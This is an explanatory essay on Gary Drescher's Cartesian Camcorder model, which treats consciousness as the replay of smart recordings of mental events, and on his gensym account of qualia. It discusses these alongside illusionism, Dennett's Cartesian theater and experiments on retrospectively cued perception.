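# Gary Drescher's Cartesian Camcorder: consciousness as recording and replay

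## Drescher's book and the puzzle of consciousness

The Cartesian Camcorder is a model of consciousness from the second chapter of Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). According to the model, a mental event (any single sensation, thought or feeling) is unconscious at the moment it happens and becomes conscious when other parts of the mind replay a record of it.

Drescher, an AI researcher, describes the mind much as a programmer describes a system, in terms of what each part passes to the next. In a companion idea, he uses the gensym, a kind of symbol in the programming language Lisp, to explain why sensations seem impossible to describe. He doesn't present either idea as a finished theory. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, interviewed him in 2016 while it was trying to work out which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. The notes, *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher,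 July 18, 2016* (2016), describe his intuitions about the algorithms behind experience as "pre-theoretical" and record his worry that neuroscience and AI might not yet be advanced enough for a compelling model of human-like consciousness.

### Drescher and *Good and Real*

Drescher received his doctorate from MIT in 1989 under Seymour Papert, an AI pioneer with a long interest in how children learn. MIT Press published Drescher's thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), as a book in 1991. In *A Constructive Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, Ramstad describes its subject as a learning system that controls a simulated robot and gathers information about the causes and effects of its actions. Drescher called the system the schema mechanism and was inspired by Jean Piaget's account of how infants come to understand the world.

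The schema mechanism represents what it has learned using the concepts it already has, and then adds new concepts. One of its techniques identifies results that an action rarely has in general but reliably has under certain conditions. For example, turning a key usually opens nothing, but it works nearly every time in the right lock. In *Made-Up Minds*, Drescher shows the mechanism reproducing several early steps in an infant's discovery that objects persist. This work isn't about consciousness, but it explains his approach in the later book. He tends to ask what a machine would have to do to end up with our impressions of consciousness, whereas a philosopher might ask what consciousness is.

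In *Good and Real*, Drescher applies that habit to a large problem. Many scientists suspect that everything in the universe unfolds mechanically, according to a simple set of rules. Yet people are conscious, they seem to make real choices, and some of those choices seem right or wrong. Drescher tries to show that all of this is compatible with a mechanical universe, even a deterministic one. He thinks it looks incompatible because, in each case, an objective account seems impossible until someone supplies a missing technical piece.

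For Drescher, choosing is a process in which a system examines what would happen if it took different actions, then picks one according to its preferences. Tom Clark's 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes Drescher's reply to the objection that an agent didn't really choose if the outcome was already settled. Drescher says one might as well claim that a motor didn't really exert force, because that outcome was settled too. Choosing and exerting force are both mechanical processes, and both still happen when they are predetermined.

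The rest of the book covers the apparent flow of time, quantum mechanics, and two standard puzzles about rational choice from which Drescher tries to derive an ethics. Only the quantum chapter bears directly on consciousness. In some popular accounts of physics, conscious observers play a special role in making reality definite. If these accounts were right, a mechanical account of the mind would face a serious problem. Drescher defends Hugh Everett's interpretation, in which observers have no such role and the universe as a whole evolves deterministically.

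The book's chapter on consciousness is titled "Dust to Lust". On Clark's reading, it argues that consciousness arises when a system that represents things begins to represent its own episodes of representing, and that consciousness is nothing more than this. Clark is sympathetic to the book, and he discloses that Drescher considers himself an ally of naturalism, the view that people are wholly part of the natural world, and had just given a talk at the invitation of the Center for Naturalism. Even so, Clark expects many readers to disagree with the book here and insist that something in consciousness transcends the brain. There is a serious argument for that reaction.

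### What a physical account seems to leave out

Philosophers call subjective experience *phenomenal consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you have a toothache. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a rock. *Qualia* (singular: *quale*) are the felt qualities that make up such experience. The usual example is the red of a ripe tomato as it looks to the person seeing it.

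The contrast between thinking and experiencing helps to isolate what these words refer to. Mandik, in *Cognitive Approaches to Phenomenal Consciousness*, borrows an example from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A person can think that the banana in a closed lunchbox is yellow while nothing looks yellow to them. When they open the box and see the banana, they may learn nothing new about it, but seeing it adds something that the thought lacked, and the word "qualia" is supposed to refer to that addition.

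A complete physical account of the person looking into the box would cover everything from the light reaching the retina, through the activity in the visual cortex, to the lips forming the word "yellow". It would explain how the brain tells yellow from green and how it stores the difference. But would it explain why seeing yellow feels like anything? In a 1995 article, David Chalmers asked why all this information-processing doesn't go on "in the dark", with no inner feel. Philosophers call this the hard problem of consciousness.

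Two older thought experiments about knowledge support the same point. In 1974 Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats have senses very different from ours, and it isn't clear how we could learn what having them is like from any amount of objective study. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about what happens in a brain when someone sees red, but has never seen red. Many people find it obvious that she doesn't know what seeing red is like. If they're right, the physical facts leave out something about the experience.

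These cases rest on an intuition that a person can reject, but it is hard to give up. Descartes tried to doubt everything he could, including the existence of the physical world, but he never doubted that his experiences had the qualities they seemed to have. Even if the whole world were a hallucination, a tomato in it would still look red.

### The main replies

Dualists take the intuition at face value and conclude that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Their best-known arguments start from what people seem able to imagine, such as a person's mind existing without their body, or an exact physical duplicate of that person with no experience at all. If such things are possible, consciousness can't be identical to anything physical. *Consciousness* traces these arguments from Descartes to Chalmers and calls it highly controversial whether they succeed. The weakest step is from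 imagining to possibility, since people can seem to imagine things that turn out to be impossible.

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system, not by what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that makes a creature wince, guard the limb and want the feeling to stop. Neurons can do that job, and in principle other materials could too. In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, Crane finds it overwhelmingly plausible that the mind is a causal mechanism with effects in behavior, which is the broader picture behind functionalism. But he notes that some philosophers reject this picture entirely because they think consciousness shows that a mechanical view distorts the mind.

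An eliminativist about some supposed mental item holds that it doesn't exist and that we should drop it from our account of the mind, much as doctors dropped evil spirits from their account of disease. Eliminativism about qualia sounds like a flat denial of the obvious. Illusionists try to do better by explaining why the existence of qualia seemed obvious.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, introduces illusionism through an analogy with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Investigators faced with an apparent case could accept it and revise physics. They could also accept it but explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that nobody is moving anything by thought and look for the trick. Dualists take the first approach to consciousness, most physicalists (who hold that everything is physical) take the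 second, and illusionists take the third. They hold that experience seems to have special phenomenal properties but doesn't, and that the task is to explain why it seems to have them.

Illusionism has a weak and a strong form. Philosophers often describe qualia as ineffable (nobody can describe them to someone who hasn't had them), intrinsic (their nature doesn't depend on their causes and effects) and private. Weak illusionists think that qualia exist and are physical, but that we misdescribe them as having these features. Strong illusionists deny that qualia exist. On their account, when a person looks at a tomato, introspection, the mind's access to its own states, misrepresents a complicated physical property of the person's brain state as a simple felt redness. Frankish calls such a property, which has nothing "feely" about it, quasi-phenomenal.

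Frankish defends the strong form and raises a good challenge to the weak one. He asks what remains of qualia once we remove everything problematic about them. If only the quasi-phenomenal property remains, the weak illusionist is already a strong one. If something more remains, the weak illusionist has to say what it is in terms that physical science could still explain, and Frankish doubts that anyone can.

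Strong illusionists must explain why consciousness seems so real and vivid, a task Frankish calls the illusion problem. They can't appeal to an inner appearance that is itself phenomenally conscious, because that would bring back what they deny. They therefore have to explain "seeming" in functional terms, for instance as a disposition to judge that one is having an experience of a certain kind. Critics think this is hopeless because, in their view, an experience that seems to hurt does hurt, and a disposition to make judgments is no substitute for that feeling. Strong illusionism remains a minority position, and Frankish acknowledges that people often dismiss it as a failure to take consciousness seriously.

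Some of these five replies are compatible. Functionalism is a view about what mental states are, and a functionalist can say either that experience is real and consists in some function, or that certain functions produce a false impression of it. The lecture notes *The explanatory gap and the hard problem* describe another position, mysterianism, which holds that the solution is beyond human understanding.

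Drew McDermott, an AI researcher like Drescher, argues that some apparent puzzles of consciousness dissolve when considered in computational terms, though he grants that a full explanation would take an elaborate argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Drescher in 2016, proposed conditions for judging a set of algorithms offered as an explanation of consciousness. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, the algorithms should seem likely to produce ordinary human experience, account for the illusions within it, fit how people's reports and behavior change after brain damage or drug use, and explain why people get confused about their own consciousness. The last condition treats the hard problem as data. Whatever the truth about Mary, some mechanism in human heads makes her case seem compelling, and a good model should describe that mechanism. Muehlhauser also recognized that a set of algorithms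 could meet every condition and still differ a good deal from the ones the brain uses.

### The Cartesian theater

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "Cartesian theater" to a characteristic mistake in mechanical accounts of consciousness. The mistake is to picture one place in the brain where everything comes together and an inner viewer watches it. In Descartes's version, the viewer was an immaterial soul. Most scientists have dropped the soul, but it's easy to do that and still keep the rest of the picture. Dennett and Kinsbourne, in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, call the result Cartesian materialism and remark that even people who explicitly reject it are often drawn to it.

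An inner viewer doesn't explain seeing. If seeing a tomato requires something in the head to watch a picture of a tomato, we still have to explain how that watcher sees the picture. Either the watcher has another watcher inside it, and so on forever, or at some stage seeing happens without a watcher, in which case the theater was unnecessary.

Dennett's precise target is the claim that the brain contains a location "arrival at which is the necessary and sufficient condition for conscious experience". His alternative is the multiple drafts model. *Book Review*, an essay on his book, explains the model by comparing the brain to a country at war. If news of a battle reaches a general on Monday and the capital on Thursday, there is no single right answer to when the country found out, because different offices hold different versions at different times. Dennett thinks the same is true of the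 brain, but the gaps there are usually too small to matter, which is why "the moment I became aware of it" seems like a well-defined moment.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *Dennett on Cartesian Theater*, finds Dennett's criticism odd. As he reads it, Dennett mainly shows that there isn't always a fact about exactly when an experience occurs, on a scale of tenths of a second, and then draws a far more radical conclusion about the flow of experience in general. That conclusion does seem to go further than the evidence about timing supports. A train's arrival has no exact instant either, if one measures finely enough, but there is still a station. The objection doesn't affect the point about the viewer, which doesn't depend on timing.

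Dennett drew a further conclusion that matters for any model like Drescher's. He holds that when information in the brain becomes available to many processes at once, including memory, speech and planning, that availability is itself the conscious state, and that no further experience has to be produced. He admits that people find this the hardest part to accept, and the hard problem is a fair statement of why.

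"Cartesian Camcorder" looks like a play on "Cartesian theater". This is a fairly safe inference from the names and the circumstances. Dennett's book had been famous for fifteen years when *Good and Real* appeared. Drescher has been affiliated with the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, where Dennett worked, and Dennett praised *Good and Real* on its jacket as the work of a "brilliant outsider". The name also raises an obvious worry, since a recording is useless unless something watches it. In Drescher's account, other parts of the same cognitive system watch the recording, either immediately or long after the event.

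## How the Cartesian Camcorder records and replays mental events

Open Philanthropy's notes of the 2016 conversation describe Drescher's model in three short paragraphs. The notes are the interviewers' summary of his main points, so little should depend on their exact wording, but the order of events is clear.

An observation by the physiologist Sigmund Exner, whom William James quoted in 1890, helps explain the Cartesian Camcorder. A person deep in thought doesn't hear a clock strike, yet can sometimes count the strokes after they have stopped. In *Consciousness as a Memory System*, Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022) use this case to ask whether the person was conscious of the strokes when they sounded.

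Suppose a woman is reading when a clock strikes four. Her auditory system responds to each stroke. Each response is a mental event, which on Drescher's model is unconscious when it occurs. An internal memory system, the Camcorder, then records it. The Camcorder records only some mental events, and the rest never become conscious.

Drescher calls the record a "smart" recording because it describes the event in concepts the woman already has, rather than copying the sound. The description includes how the event relates to her and to other things. Roughly, it contains the information that the hall clock struck, that it struck again, and that she was reading at the time. Someone who had never come across a clock would presumably record the same sounds differently, perhaps as four clangs from the next room.

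A few seconds later she looks up from her book. The parts of her mind that handle counting, speech and planning now draw on the record, and this replay is her consciousness of the strokes. She counts four and realizes that she has a train to catch. If she had been waiting for the clock, only the delay would have been different. The replay would have followed each stroke almost at once, and she would say that she simply heard it.

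Replaying a record is also a mental event, so the Camcorder can record it, just as someone can make a video of themselves watching a video. When the woman replays this second record, she becomes conscious of having noticed the strokes, and she may think how odd it is that she heard the clock without being conscious of it at the time. Replaying the first record was enough to make her conscious of the strokes themselves.

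Clark calls this kind of self-representation recursion, and he stresses that the recursion is consciousness. If replay instead generated consciousness as something extra, a complete description of replay would still leave consciousness unexplained. On Clark's view there is no later stage to describe, just as there is no later stage at which the motion of molecules in a gas produces its heat. Clark adds that only a particular type of recursion counts. Without that qualification, a program that logs its own states would also count, because it represents its own representing.

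### Why events seem conscious in themselves

A pain seems conscious in itself from its first instant, without needing a replay. Drescher explains this by arguing that people can check whether a mental event is conscious only by replaying its record, and the replay is what makes them conscious of it. They therefore find that every event they check is conscious. Similarly, someone who opens a refrigerator to see whether the light is on will always find it on, and might conclude that it never goes out.

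The psychologist Susan Blackmore is similarly suspicious of introspection. When she asks what she is conscious of now, she finds a unified stream of experience and a self observing it. When she looks back over the last few moments, she finds several separate threads and no single stream. She concludes that introspecting on the present creates the apparent difference between conscious and unconscious events. Drescher's view is less radical. He accepts a real difference between events that the system replays and events that it doesn't, and denies only that the difference lies in the events themselves.

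If every mental event would pass the check whether or not it was conscious from the start, then passing isn't evidence that it was. But this doesn't show that unchecked events are unconscious. We can find out whether a refrigerator's light goes off when the door closes by finding the switch or leaving a camera inside. To do the same for a mind, we would need some way to tell whether a person experienced an event that they never replayed.

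### Who watches the recording?

The parts of the mind that replay a record can each have a limited job, so none of them has to be an inner viewer like the one in the Cartesian theater. In the clock example, one part counts the strokes and another puts the result into words, and neither has to hear anything. If the Camcorder stored raw sound, whatever played it back would have to hear it all over again, and we would have to explain that second hearing. A smart recording avoids this because it already identifies the sounds as strokes of a clock. A process that only has to count strokes can be simple enough that it plainly contains no viewer of its own.

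That stops the regress of viewers, but the theater, as Dennett and Kinsbourne define it, is also a privileged medium in the brain where the order in which events occur fixes the order in which they seem to occur. The Camcorder somewhat resembles such a medium, since it is a memory system through which events pass on their way to consciousness. But its records can include the information that one event came before another, so the order in which events seem to occur need not depend on when they are replayed. The woman replays the strokes after looking up, yet they still seem to her to have come before she looked up.

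The model does treat replay as the dividing line between conscious and unconscious events, and the cutaneous rabbit illusion shows what this commits Drescher to. An experimenter taps a person's arm at equal intervals, five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder. The person feels the taps hop up the arm like a small rabbit, including at places that nobody touched. The brain can't place the early hops until the later taps arrive. Perhaps the person first felt the early taps at the wrist and the later ones overwrote the memory, or perhaps the person became conscious of the taps only after all of them had arrived. The Camcorder fits the second explanation more naturally, since the brain can revise a record before anything replays it. Dennett denies that there is any fact about which explanation is true. Drescher could concede that replay has no exact starting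 time, since different parts of the system may use a record at different moments, but he can't give up the distinction between replayed and unreplayed records.

### How an unconscious replay can make an event conscious

In Drescher's account, a replay can make a mental event conscious even though the replay is itself unconscious when it happens. If the replay had to be conscious first, it would need a replay of its own, and so on without end.

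Higher-order theories of consciousness face the same problem. On David Rosenthal's version, which Mandik sets out, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in that state, and the thought doesn't have to be conscious itself. Rosenthal distinguishes two senses of "conscious". A person can be conscious *of* something, such as a mug on the desk, and a mental state can be conscious as opposed to subliminal. He explains the second sense in terms of the first. A perception of a red apple is conscious because the person is conscious of having it. Similarly, a singer becomes famous because many people know of her, and they don't have to be famous themselves.

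The same answer works for Drescher. An unconscious replay makes the strokes conscious, and the chain can stop there. Critics of higher-order theories reply that a stone doesn't become conscious when someone thinks about it, and ask why a sensation should. A defender can say that the stone isn't one of the thinker's own mental states, and that a "conscious" state is simply one that its owner is aware of being in. The structure of the replay doesn't settle whether this is all there is to a pain that hurts, which is the hard problem again.

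Rosenthal's theory requires a thought about a state, whereas Drescher's requires a record of an event. Thoughts and records can both be wrong. Mandik imagines three people who each have the thought that they are seeing a red apple. The first is seeing one, the second is seeing a green apple, and the third isn't seeing anything. Rosenthal accepts that the experience seems the same to all three. Drescher defines consciousness of an event as the replay of its record, and it's unclear how this applies to the third person, because there was no event to record. But a false record would supply the same processes with the same description as a true one, so it's hard to see how that person could notice anything missing. Drescher would probably do best to agree with Rosenthal here and say that the record determines how things seem.

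### Experiences that nobody replays

If replay is consciousness, then nobody experiences an event that they never replay. One test case in Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* is an ankle injury that he doesn't notice right away. Drescher's model implies that such an injury can't hurt until the person notices it, unless noticing requires more than replay. Many people would say that it can hurt before then.

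The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for uses such as reasoning and speech. He could say that the woman experienced the strokes as they sounded and gained access to them only later. His best-known evidence comes from George Sperling's 1960 experiments on very brief visual memory. In a typical version, people saw three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four letters when they tried to report the whole display, although they felt that they had seen them all. In other trials, a tone after the letters had gone indicated which row to report, and people could name about three of the four letters in that row. They hadn't known in advance which row they would have to report, so about nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone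 sounded. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) note in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* that such cues can help for up to a second after the display.

Block concludes that experience "overflows" access, meaning that people experience more than they can access. Drescher's model allows a different explanation, in which all the letters leave short-lived traces and the tone determines which ones the system replays in detail. The feeling of having seen every letter would come from an accurate but sketchy record, such as "a full block of letters". Block's conclusion follows only if the tone gave people access to experiences they had already had. His argument is much weaker if a cue can make someone conscious of a stimulus for the first time after it has gone.

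Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) looked for an effect of this kind in *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, though neither they nor Sperling set out to test Drescher's model. They showed people a single, barely visible patch of stripes. Anyone can remember one patch, so a failure to report it couldn't be due to a shortage of memory. After the patch disappeared, a cue drew attention to where it had been. People then detected the patch more reliably, judged the tilt of its stripes more accurately and rated it as more visible. The effect was still robust when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch, well after the 100 to 150 milliseconds in which the early sensory representation builds up.

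The cue might have made people see patches they would otherwise have missed, or it might only have stopped a faint experience from fading. Thibault and colleagues designed a follow-up to separate these possibilities, and analyzed results from 17 people. A patch appeared for 50 milliseconds inside one of two circles, and one circle dimmed briefly 100 milliseconds before the patch, or 100 or 400 milliseconds after it. The participants then rotated a second patch to match the tilt they remembered. The researchers modeled the probability of an error of size $x$ as

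$$p(x) = \frac{P}{2\pi} + (1-P)\,f_\kappa(x)$$

Here $P$ is the proportion of guesses, which are equally likely to land at any angle. $f_\kappa$ is a bell-shaped curve around the correct answer that narrows as the precision $\kappa$ rises. A cue should raise $\kappa$ if it keeps experiences from fading, and lower $P$ if it makes missed patches visible.

Without a cue, people guessed on about 45% of trials. They guessed less often when the cue was on the correct side than when it was on the wrong side, even if it came after the patch. This effect was large when the cue came 100 milliseconds after the patch (1.23 standard deviations) and smaller at 400 milliseconds (0.42). The side of the cue did not significantly affect precision.

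This is what we'd expect from Drescher's model, but it doesn't refute Block. People might have experienced every patch for an instant and then, without a cue, lost some of them completely, which would also look like guessing. Thibault and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that someone who can't report a single patch less than a second later never consciously saw it. A defender of Block would reject that assumption, and a test that relies on reports can't easily settle the disagreement.

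*Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words* (Garnier-Allain, Pressnitzer and Sergent, 2023) describes an experiment closer to the clock example. Participants sorted words played to one ear while occasional target words played to the other. A cue toward the neglected ear helped people identify a target even when it came more than half a second after the word had ended. The cue led people to hear more of the words fully and miss fewer of them entirely, rather than making words gradually clearer.

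In *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024) confirmed that late cues affect perception and found that people relied on them more as the target became harder to see. The evidence is therefore strongest for stimuli near the limit of perception or outside attention. Drescher's claim also covers a loud bell that someone is listening for and would notice without a cue.

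A recent experiment bears on smart recordings. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) flashed words for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols, which disrupt a word's visual trace but can leave a trace of its meaning. About a fifth of a second later, participants heard a spoken word that was either related to the hidden word, such as "porcupine" for "hedgehog", or unrelated, such as "automaton". Related words made people better at detecting and naming the hidden word, even after the researchers corrected for lucky guesses, but no better at saying whether it was in capitals. When people named the word correctly, they were right about the capitals 92.9% of the time after an unrelated word and 86.3% after a related one. It seems that people can become conscious of what a word was without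 some of the details of how it looked, as one would expect if the system replayed a description. But the researchers deliberately disrupted the visual details, and records of ordinary seeing may contain many more of them.

### Consciousness as memory

Budson and colleagues, working from neurology, reach a view close to Drescher's. They argue that consciousness evolved as part of episodic memory, the memory for past events, which also lets people recombine those events to plan for the future. On their theory, people remember perceiving the world, perhaps half a second late, and never perceive it directly. The memory places the event at its proper time, so they don't notice the delay.

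Budson and colleagues apply the same idea to decisions. In an experiment that Dennett described, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter gave patients a button that supposedly advanced a slide projector. The button did nothing, and a signal from electrodes in the motor cortex advanced the slides. The patients felt that the projector was anticipating them, changing the slide just before they decided to press the button. In Budson and colleagues' explanation, the patients decided unconsciously and only then became conscious of deciding, by remembering it.

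One objection to both theories is that people with severe amnesia are conscious, although they form almost no lasting memories of events. Budson and colleagues can reply that they count working memory, which holds information for seconds, as part of the same conscious memory system. Drescher can reply that replay may be immediate, so a record doesn't have to last. But the more briefly a record lasts, the less his model differs from Dennett's view that information is conscious when many processes in the brain can use it.

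Memories that people use without being aware of them pose a harder problem. In a 2017 experiment by Trübutschek and colleagues, people had to say where a target had appeared a little earlier. They did better than chance even on trials where they reported seeing nothing, and brain recordings suggested that they hadn't simply failed to report a glimpse of the target. Budson and colleagues call such findings problematic for their theory, but they doubt that the unseen trials involve true working memory and compare them to other unconscious influences on behavior.

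Drescher could argue that a trace that only biases a guess isn't a smart recording, because it doesn't represent the target as something the person saw. This reply is plausible, but it means that not every later use of stored information counts as replay. The record has to represent the event as part of the person's own mental life, and Drescher needs to say what that involves without defining it in terms of consciousness.

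## Drescher's account of qualia and its relation to illusionism

A smart recording describes an event in concepts that a person already has, but that description has limits. The woman who replays the strokes of the hall clock can report that there were four and that she was reading at the time. If a friend who was born deaf asks her what a stroke sounded like, she can say almost nothing. Drescher's second idea, qualia as gensyms, concerns this limit.

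### A symbol with no parts

A Lisp program that generates code often needs a new symbol that won't clash with any existing one. A function named `gensym`, short for "generate symbol", creates it, and programmers call the result a gensym too. Open Philanthropy quotes the definition in *Good and Real*: a gensym "has no parts or properties, as far as the Lisp program can discern", apart from its unique identity. In pseudocode:

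```
a = gensym()
b = gensym()
c = a

same(a, c)     ->  yes
same(a, b)     ->  no
describe(a)    ->  nothing to report
```

The program can determine that `a` and `c` hold the same symbol and that `b` holds a different one, but not how the two symbols differ.

Real gensyms don't quite fit Drescher's definition, which ignores their names and keeps only their identity. According to LispWorks' *Function GENSYM* (1996), each one has a printed name, made of a prefix and a number, that a program could read. But the name doesn't determine which symbol it is. In one of the examples there, two gensyms both print as `#:G100`, and Lisp still treats them as different.

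Drescher suggests the brain might handle sensations in a similar way. When light from a tomato reaches the eye, the visual system does a great deal of computing, and the Camcorder might then receive only a label, which it can match against the labels in earlier records. The person can therefore tell that the tomato looks like yesterday's tomato and unlike the lettuce. But the label carries no information about how the visual system computed it, so she finds nothing to report when she asks herself what the red consists of.

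On Drescher's model, people can't describe their sensations because they have too little access to them. A neuroscientist with good enough instruments could in principle find the pattern of neural activity that implements someone's sensation of red, and would then know details of it that the person having the sensation doesn't. This reverses a common explanation of ineffability, which philosophers have often connected with privileged access, the special knowledge each person has of their own sensations.

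The model can also accommodate the case of Mary, the neuroscientist who has never seen red. She might know which pattern of neural firing serves as the label for red in other people's brains, but reading about that pattern doesn't produce it in her own visual system. When she first sees a tomato, her Camcorder records a label it has never recorded before, and from then on she can recognize it. She has gained something, though not necessarily a fact that her neuroscience left out.

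Chalmers had arrived at a similar account by January 1990 in *Consciousness and Cognition*, a paper he was never happy enough with to publish. On his account, three kinds of cone cell respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, and the brain recodes their output on red-green, yellow-blue and light-dark scales. The original wavelength information has been lost by the time the signal reaches the parts of the brain that control speech, and those parts have no access to the neurons' structure either. A person who tries to say how two patches differ can therefore only answer that one is red and the other is green.

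Chalmers adds that color and taste seem more mysterious to people than shape does. The visual system preserves a lot of information about shape, while color and taste seem to involve much more recoding. This fits Drescher's model well. A person can explain a hexagon to someone who has never seen one, because it has sides to count. The model also fits the fact that practice makes some sensations easier to describe. A trained musician can hear and name the three notes in a chord that a beginner hears as a single sound with a certain mood. Other theories could explain these cases too, but the cases suggest that ineffability comes in degrees and depends on what a person can pick out.

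### Partial ineffability and the inverted spectrum

Bare gensyms can't fully explain color, because any two gensyms are either the same or different, whereas orange looks more like red than like blue. Open Philanthropy's notes therefore include a more general version, in which the brain passes on some comparisons along with the labels. For color, these might include differences in brightness and distances between hues. A person could then say that orange is closer to red than to blue, but still couldn't say what orange itself is like. Similar versions might work for sounds, tastes and perhaps pain.

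*A Role for Qualia* asks why a certain pattern of firing neurons gives someone a visual experience and not, say, the sound of middle C. The comparisons help with this question. If red and middle C were bare labels, they would differ in the same way as red and orange. Comparisons place red among the hues and middle C among the pitches. That could explain why people sort their sensations into separate senses, but not why one family of labels looks like something and the other sounds like something.

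A made-up example shows how much the comparisons matter. An engineer builds two creatures that see the same six hues: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet. Both creatures use the same six internal labels, numbered 0 to 5, which only the engineer can inspect. In the first creature, red light triggers label 0, orange triggers label 1, and so on through violet. The engineer may wire the second creature differently, as long as each hue gets its own label.

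If the creatures have only bare labels, they can never detect a difference in wiring by comparing notes. Both will report that tomatoes match tomatoes and don't match the sky. The engineer has six labels to choose from for red, five for orange, and so on, so the number of wirings that the creatures can't tell apart is

$$6! = 6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 720$$

Now suppose that the labels sit on a wheel and that each creature also has access to the distance between any two of them,

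$$d(i,j) = \min(|i-j|,\ 6-|i-j|)$$

so that neighbors are 1 apart and opposites are 3 apart. A different wiring now escapes notice only if it preserves every distance. Red can still have any of the six labels, but orange must have one of the two next to it, and after that only one arrangement of the other hues gives the right distances. That leaves 6 × 2 = 12 wirings, including the one that matches the first creature. The engineer can safely give every hue the label of its opposite. If she exchanges only red and blue, the second creature will report that orange looks more like blue than like red, and the game is up.

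Human color vision is less symmetrical than this wheel. For example, pure yellow is much lighter than pure blue. If the creatures could also report that yellow is the lightest hue, only two wirings would fit their reports, the matching one and one that swaps red with blue and orange with green. Another comparison of the right kind would rule out the second.

The second creature has an inverted spectrum. *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) traces this thought experiment to John Locke, who published it in 1690. Two people both call grass green and tomatoes red, but perhaps grass gives one of them the experience that tomatoes give the other. This seems possible, and it seems that nobody could ever find out. The gensym model explains both impressions, because neither person's records contain anything that would rule out the inversion.

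It doesn't follow that there is a hidden fact about whether one person's red is the same as another's. The engineer can compare her creatures' labels because she used the same six in both. Two Lisp programs running separately have no gensyms in common, and two brains may have no labels in common either. In that case, we could compare the roles the labels play in each person and the neurons that implement the labels, but there might be nothing else to compare.

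Dennett also discusses an inversion within one person. You wake up one morning to find that the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. A surgeon could have caused this by inverting the signals early in your visual system, for example in the optic nerve, or by inverting only the links to memory that you use to compare today's colors with yesterday's. By hypothesis, only the early inversion changes your qualia, yet you couldn't tell which operation you had undergone. Dennett concludes that you wouldn't know the state of your own qualia without outside help, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that people know their qualia directly. The same would be true on Drescher's model, because you would notice that a new label didn't match the old ones but couldn't tell from the mismatch alone which had changed.

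### Where is the blue?

As described so far, the gensym model explains what people say and judge about color. Mitchell Porter objects in *Consciousness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that this leaves out the color itself. Physics describes particles and fields, and neuroscience describes ions moving through membranes. None of these is blue, yet he sees blue, and he wants to know where it is. Explaining why people use the word "blue", or how the brain classifies something as blue, does not answer his question.

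In an exchange with Porter on the same forum, a defender of the gensym idea replied that the brain itself assigns the label, through a process the person can't observe, and that experiencing blue is feeling one's own cognitive system assign it. The defender distinguished this label from the word "blue", since people see blue whether or not their language has a word for it.

Porter thinks replies of this kind are unwittingly dualist. A physical description of neurons covers ions and electric fields, so someone who says that it *feels* a certain way for those neurons to fire has added a property that the description didn't contain. I think Porter is right about the wording of the reply, and Drescher's defenders would do better to drop the word "feel". They could say that seeing blue consists in having the label available for replay, together with everything the label sets off. That position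 is consistent, but Porter finds exactly this claim incredible.

Porter's critics also compared color to chess. Examining the atoms of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, won't reveal any chess, because the chess is in the large-scale pattern of what the machine does. This is a good answer to anyone who expects some part of the brain to be blue. But many people think an account of all the classifying and comparing would still leave some blue to explain. The analogy gives them no reason to change their minds, because nobody thinks any chess is left to explain once we know how Deep Blue selects its moves. The defender of gensyms conceded a different point, that someone still has to work out how the brain represents colors so that they vary in shade independently of sounds.

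*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* addresses the difficulty using the zombie that dualists imagine, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Suppose that a zombie's brain encodes red as a primitive that the zombie can't analyze. The zombie will then talk about the mysterious redness of red, just as we do. The writer still feels that the zombie isn't experiencing the redness, but can't say what it is doing instead. Illusionists will take that failure as evidence for their view. Realists will reply that the failure is to be expected if redness is ineffable.

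Chalmers holds that consciousness is mysterious but that claims about consciousness are not, because making a claim is behavior, which cognitive science can in principle explain. His account of lost information explains the claims, and he means it to cohere with consciousness, not to explain it away. Someone can therefore accept the whole gensym model as an account of what people say about qualia and still reject Drescher's view of experience.

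Frankish uses an argument that challenges that position. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs by causes that have nothing to do with UFOs, we have a reason to discount the belief. Similarly, if lost information explains why people believe in qualia, then qualia that play no part in the explanation seem superfluous. Chalmers acknowledges the force of this argument without accepting its conclusion. The argument counts against qualia that exist over and above the brain's labels, but not against qualia that simply are those labels, since the labels cause our beliefs about qualia.

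### Is Drescher an illusionist?

Drescher identifies consciousness with replay, and replay really happens, so he isn't an eliminativist about consciousness. He rejects only the idea that mental events are conscious in themselves. He thinks people get this idea from the way they check those events.

Drescher's view of qualia is harder to classify. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he hypothesizes that algorithms resembling gensyms might implement qualia. This makes him sound like a realist with a deflationary theory, since qualia must exist if something implements them.

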